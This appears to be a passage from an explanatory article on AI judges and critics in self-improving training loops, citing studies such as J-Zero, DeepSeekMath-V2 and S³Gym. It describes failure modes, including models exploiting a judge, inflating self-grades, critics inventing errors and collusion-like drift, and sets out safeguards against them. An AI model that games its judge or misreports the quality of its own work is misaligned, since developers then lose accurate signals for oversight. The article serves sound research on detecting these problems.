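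### Should a judge compare answers or score them separately?

Like ranking, comparing two answers cancels out a judge's leniency towards both. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested whether comparisons also carry more information. The researchers used only correct solutions to problems that the best older models had all solved, so the number of right answers couldn't distinguish the models. They used these solutions to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder problems in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

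| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| A judge compares two solutions | 0.26 |
| A judge scores each solution separately | 1.01 |
| Assume each new model equals the average older model | About 1.4 |

Separate scoring was not significantly better than the simple assumption. Comparison did much better overall, but it was unreliable in mathematics and science, where it did not beat the assumption in four of the ten periods tested. The study measured how well judges predict ability, not how well their verdicts train a model, so it is only indirect evidence about feedback loops.

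A developer whose judge compares pairs of outputs should also have it compare new outputs with a fixed set of old ones, because win rates within one model generation can't show progress.

### Letting the judge change with the model

A frozen judge may become the limit on what a model can learn. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, update the judge without training it on its own scores. In their loop, one model writes difficult tasks, a second learns to answer them, and a reward model scores the answers. The reward model then learns from two kinds of preference pair:

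- The answering model's reply is better than the task-writer's reply to the same task.
- A reply assembled from answers to smaller subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt.

Over ten rounds, the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. The largest gain, from 85.08% to 89.85%, was on hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, so the judge had become less easily misled by polish. With a frozen judge, the answering model improved at a similar rate for three rounds and then levelled off. It finished 1.66 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones than it did with the updated judge.

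The assumed order of the pairs was often wrong at first. Chu and colleagues checked it with Claude Opus 4.8, whose judgments in round 1 matched the assumed order for 87.9% of the first kind of pair but only 21.1% of the second. Training used equal numbers of each, so only about 55% of the labels were right by this measure. From round 4, once the answering model could handle the subtasks, most labels for the second kind were right.

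The results also depended on the starting models. The judge was an existing reward model already trained on preference data, so it did not have to learn to judge from scratch. The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The smaller one gained 9.5 points on checkable tasks and 11.2 on open-ended ones, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 1.9 and 0.4. Another Qwen model graded some of the open-ended tests, so the results on checkable tasks are better evidence.

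*ImageRSI* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes more precautions when updating a judge of generated images. It keeps the image generator frozen, holds the judge fixed during each task, and gives each set of training records a version number. A new judge has to pass an evaluation before it replaces the old one. Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the final images against checklists. Its grades on the test requests don't feed back into generation, but its grades on a separate set of requests helped build the system's library of advice on writing prompts.

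Training reduced the judge's average error from 0.598 to 0.403. This error measures distance from another model's scores, so the drop could reflect better imitation of that model. But when the trained judge guided the repair of faulty images, the share of requests that met every checklist item rose from 38.6% to 48.2%. Han and colleagues tested the stages of one update and left repeated cycles to future work.

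*S³Gym* (2026) compares self-judging with rewards that a program calculates. In seven text-based games, models chose each move and predicted its immediate reward without seeing the real one. Over 116,117 steps, the models' accuracy in predicting whether a move would earn anything ranged from 49.6% in a chess task to 88.1% in *Plants vs. Zombies*. The higher figures were easier to reach because many moves earned nothing.

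More accurate judging was not associated with larger gains at the next test (correlation −0.010). Each test had only three episodes, so chance may have hidden a weak link. The models reused their experience as text in the prompt and were not retrained.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on its self-judged play. Its score in a game about trust rose from 0 to as high as 30, but its score in *Plants vs. Zombies* fell from 23 to 6 and stayed there. The hidden rewards showed this drop after the first round of training. Possible causes include poor self-judging and overfitting to the easier practice games.

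### Critics tied to outside results

A critic is a judge that also explains what is wrong with an answer. Kimi K2's critic keeps learning from the current model's attempts at checkable tasks, so its training data includes the kind of answers the model now writes. On its page about K2, Kimi gives mathematics and competition coding as examples of checkable tasks, and writing a research report as an example of an uncheckable one.

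Other systems connect the critic to results more directly. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) rewards a critic when its verdict on a final answer matches the answer key. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains a critic of web pages on what happens when a browser runs them. The critic is given only the requirements and the code, so it has to learn to find the faults from those. By contrast, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critic when its advice improves an answer, but another model judges whether it did, so the reward isn't checked against anything outside the models.

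*AudioRSI* gives equal weight to the checked result and a score from the model's own comparisons, which ranges from 0 to 1. If a right answer earns 1 for the checked result and a wrong one earns 0, a wrong answer that wins every comparison can only tie with a right answer that loses them all. The model's comparisons can therefore rank right answers against each other, but they can't put a wrong answer above a right one.

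Checking the final answer isn't enough for a mathematical proof, because faulty reasoning can still reach the right result. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore started from experts' scores: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The critic's reward for its score was

1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

A critic trained to match expert scores could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors. A second critic, also trained on expert scores, therefore checked whether the reported errors were real, and the first critic's reward was multiplied by the second's score.

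They also rewarded the proof-writing model for judging itself honestly:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-review

Under this scheme, a model gains nothing by inflating the grade it gives its own proof, unlike a model that sets its own reward. If a proof deserves a grade of 0, a model that claims it is perfect gets a reward of 0, while one that admits the flaws and explains them correctly gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate review gets 1.

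As the proofs became harder to mark, Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The critic analysed each proof many times, and further checks tested the errors it reported. If enough analyses with the lowest score passed these checks, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a real error, it got 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, so the critic's output was used to train the next critic.

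Repeated analysis catches errors that the critic detects only some of the time. If one analysis has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only 4% of the time. But if the critic can't detect the flaw at all, more analyses won't help, and the next critic will learn to treat the flawed proof as correct. It is therefore important that experts check the final model's proofs. Experts found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

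### Where no anchor is cheap

Users notice faults that judges miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise faulty answers with and without a user's complaint. They selected the cases where only the revision that used the complaint fixed the fault, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. In cases from real conversations, Gemini chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time when a large model wrote the revisions, and 54% when a small one did.

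Those figures are uncertain because a model decided whether each fault had been fixed, and its decisions on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's. Agreement was much better for faults the researchers had planted. On these, Gemini chose the corrected answer 54.6% of the time for the large model and about 81% for the small one. When the small model judged its own revisions, its accuracy was 67.6%.

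Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that the large model picked the right revision 87.7% of the time for faults it could fix unaided, but 72.2% of the time for faults it could fix only after a complaint. A model that judges its own work is therefore less reliable on the faults it needs help to fix.

User complaints could serve as a fixed reference for checking a judge, but about half of those in the study were matters of personal preference or otherwise didn't apply to other users. Testing a judge with planted faults also takes little effort, but the test is easy to pass. When the only difference between two answers was the planted fault, Gemini preferred the original at least 96% of the time. It did much worse when a model had rewritten both answers, because it then had to weigh the fault against changes in style.

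Open-ended writing has no answer key, and even adding a deliberate error is difficult. When researchers edited answers to make them wrong, human checks found that the edits had worked on 92% of technical answers but only 59% of creative ones. The human annotators also found long answers too difficult to compare, as they struggled to follow small details and often lacked the expertise. A developer may need many readers to judge creative work and has to accept that they will disagree.

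When people can't check a whole answer, experts can sometimes check smaller parts of it. Confirming an error that a critic has reported is easier than finding it, which is why the second critic in *DeepSeekMath-V2* was useful. But this doesn't help with errors that no critic reports, and checking the judge on a sample of easier problems can't show how it behaves on harder ones.

### When to stop a loop

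| Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| New judges keep raising the scores of the fixed old outputs | Leniency |
| Scores rise, but human ratings or checked results don't | The model is exploiting the judge |
| Agreement between the judge and people falls below a set limit | The judge is getting worse |
| Most answers to the same prompt get equal scores | The scores no longer guide training |
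| Answers become more alike without getting better | Homogenisation |
| The judge's favour towards related models grows | Collusion-like drift |

When all answers get the same score, it may be better to give the judge more specific criteria that can separate them than to end training. When every answer meets a criterion, *RuACT* (2026) has a model propose more specific ones and keeps up to three that only some answers meet. People still need to check that the new criteria describe something worth rewarding.

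The developer should set the limits before the loop starts, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result while the score is rising. Chu and colleagues stopped training when the average result on either checkable or open-ended tasks began to fall, and kept the version from just before the decline. If the developer uses the same tests to choose when to stop and to measure the final result, that result will tend to be too high, so the final report needs a second set of tests.

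After stopping training, a developer is safer returning to an earlier model and judge than continuing with a better judge, which did not undo the damage in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. A developer who can't check the outputs at all can only keep the number of generations very small, since the judge's scores may not show a decline.
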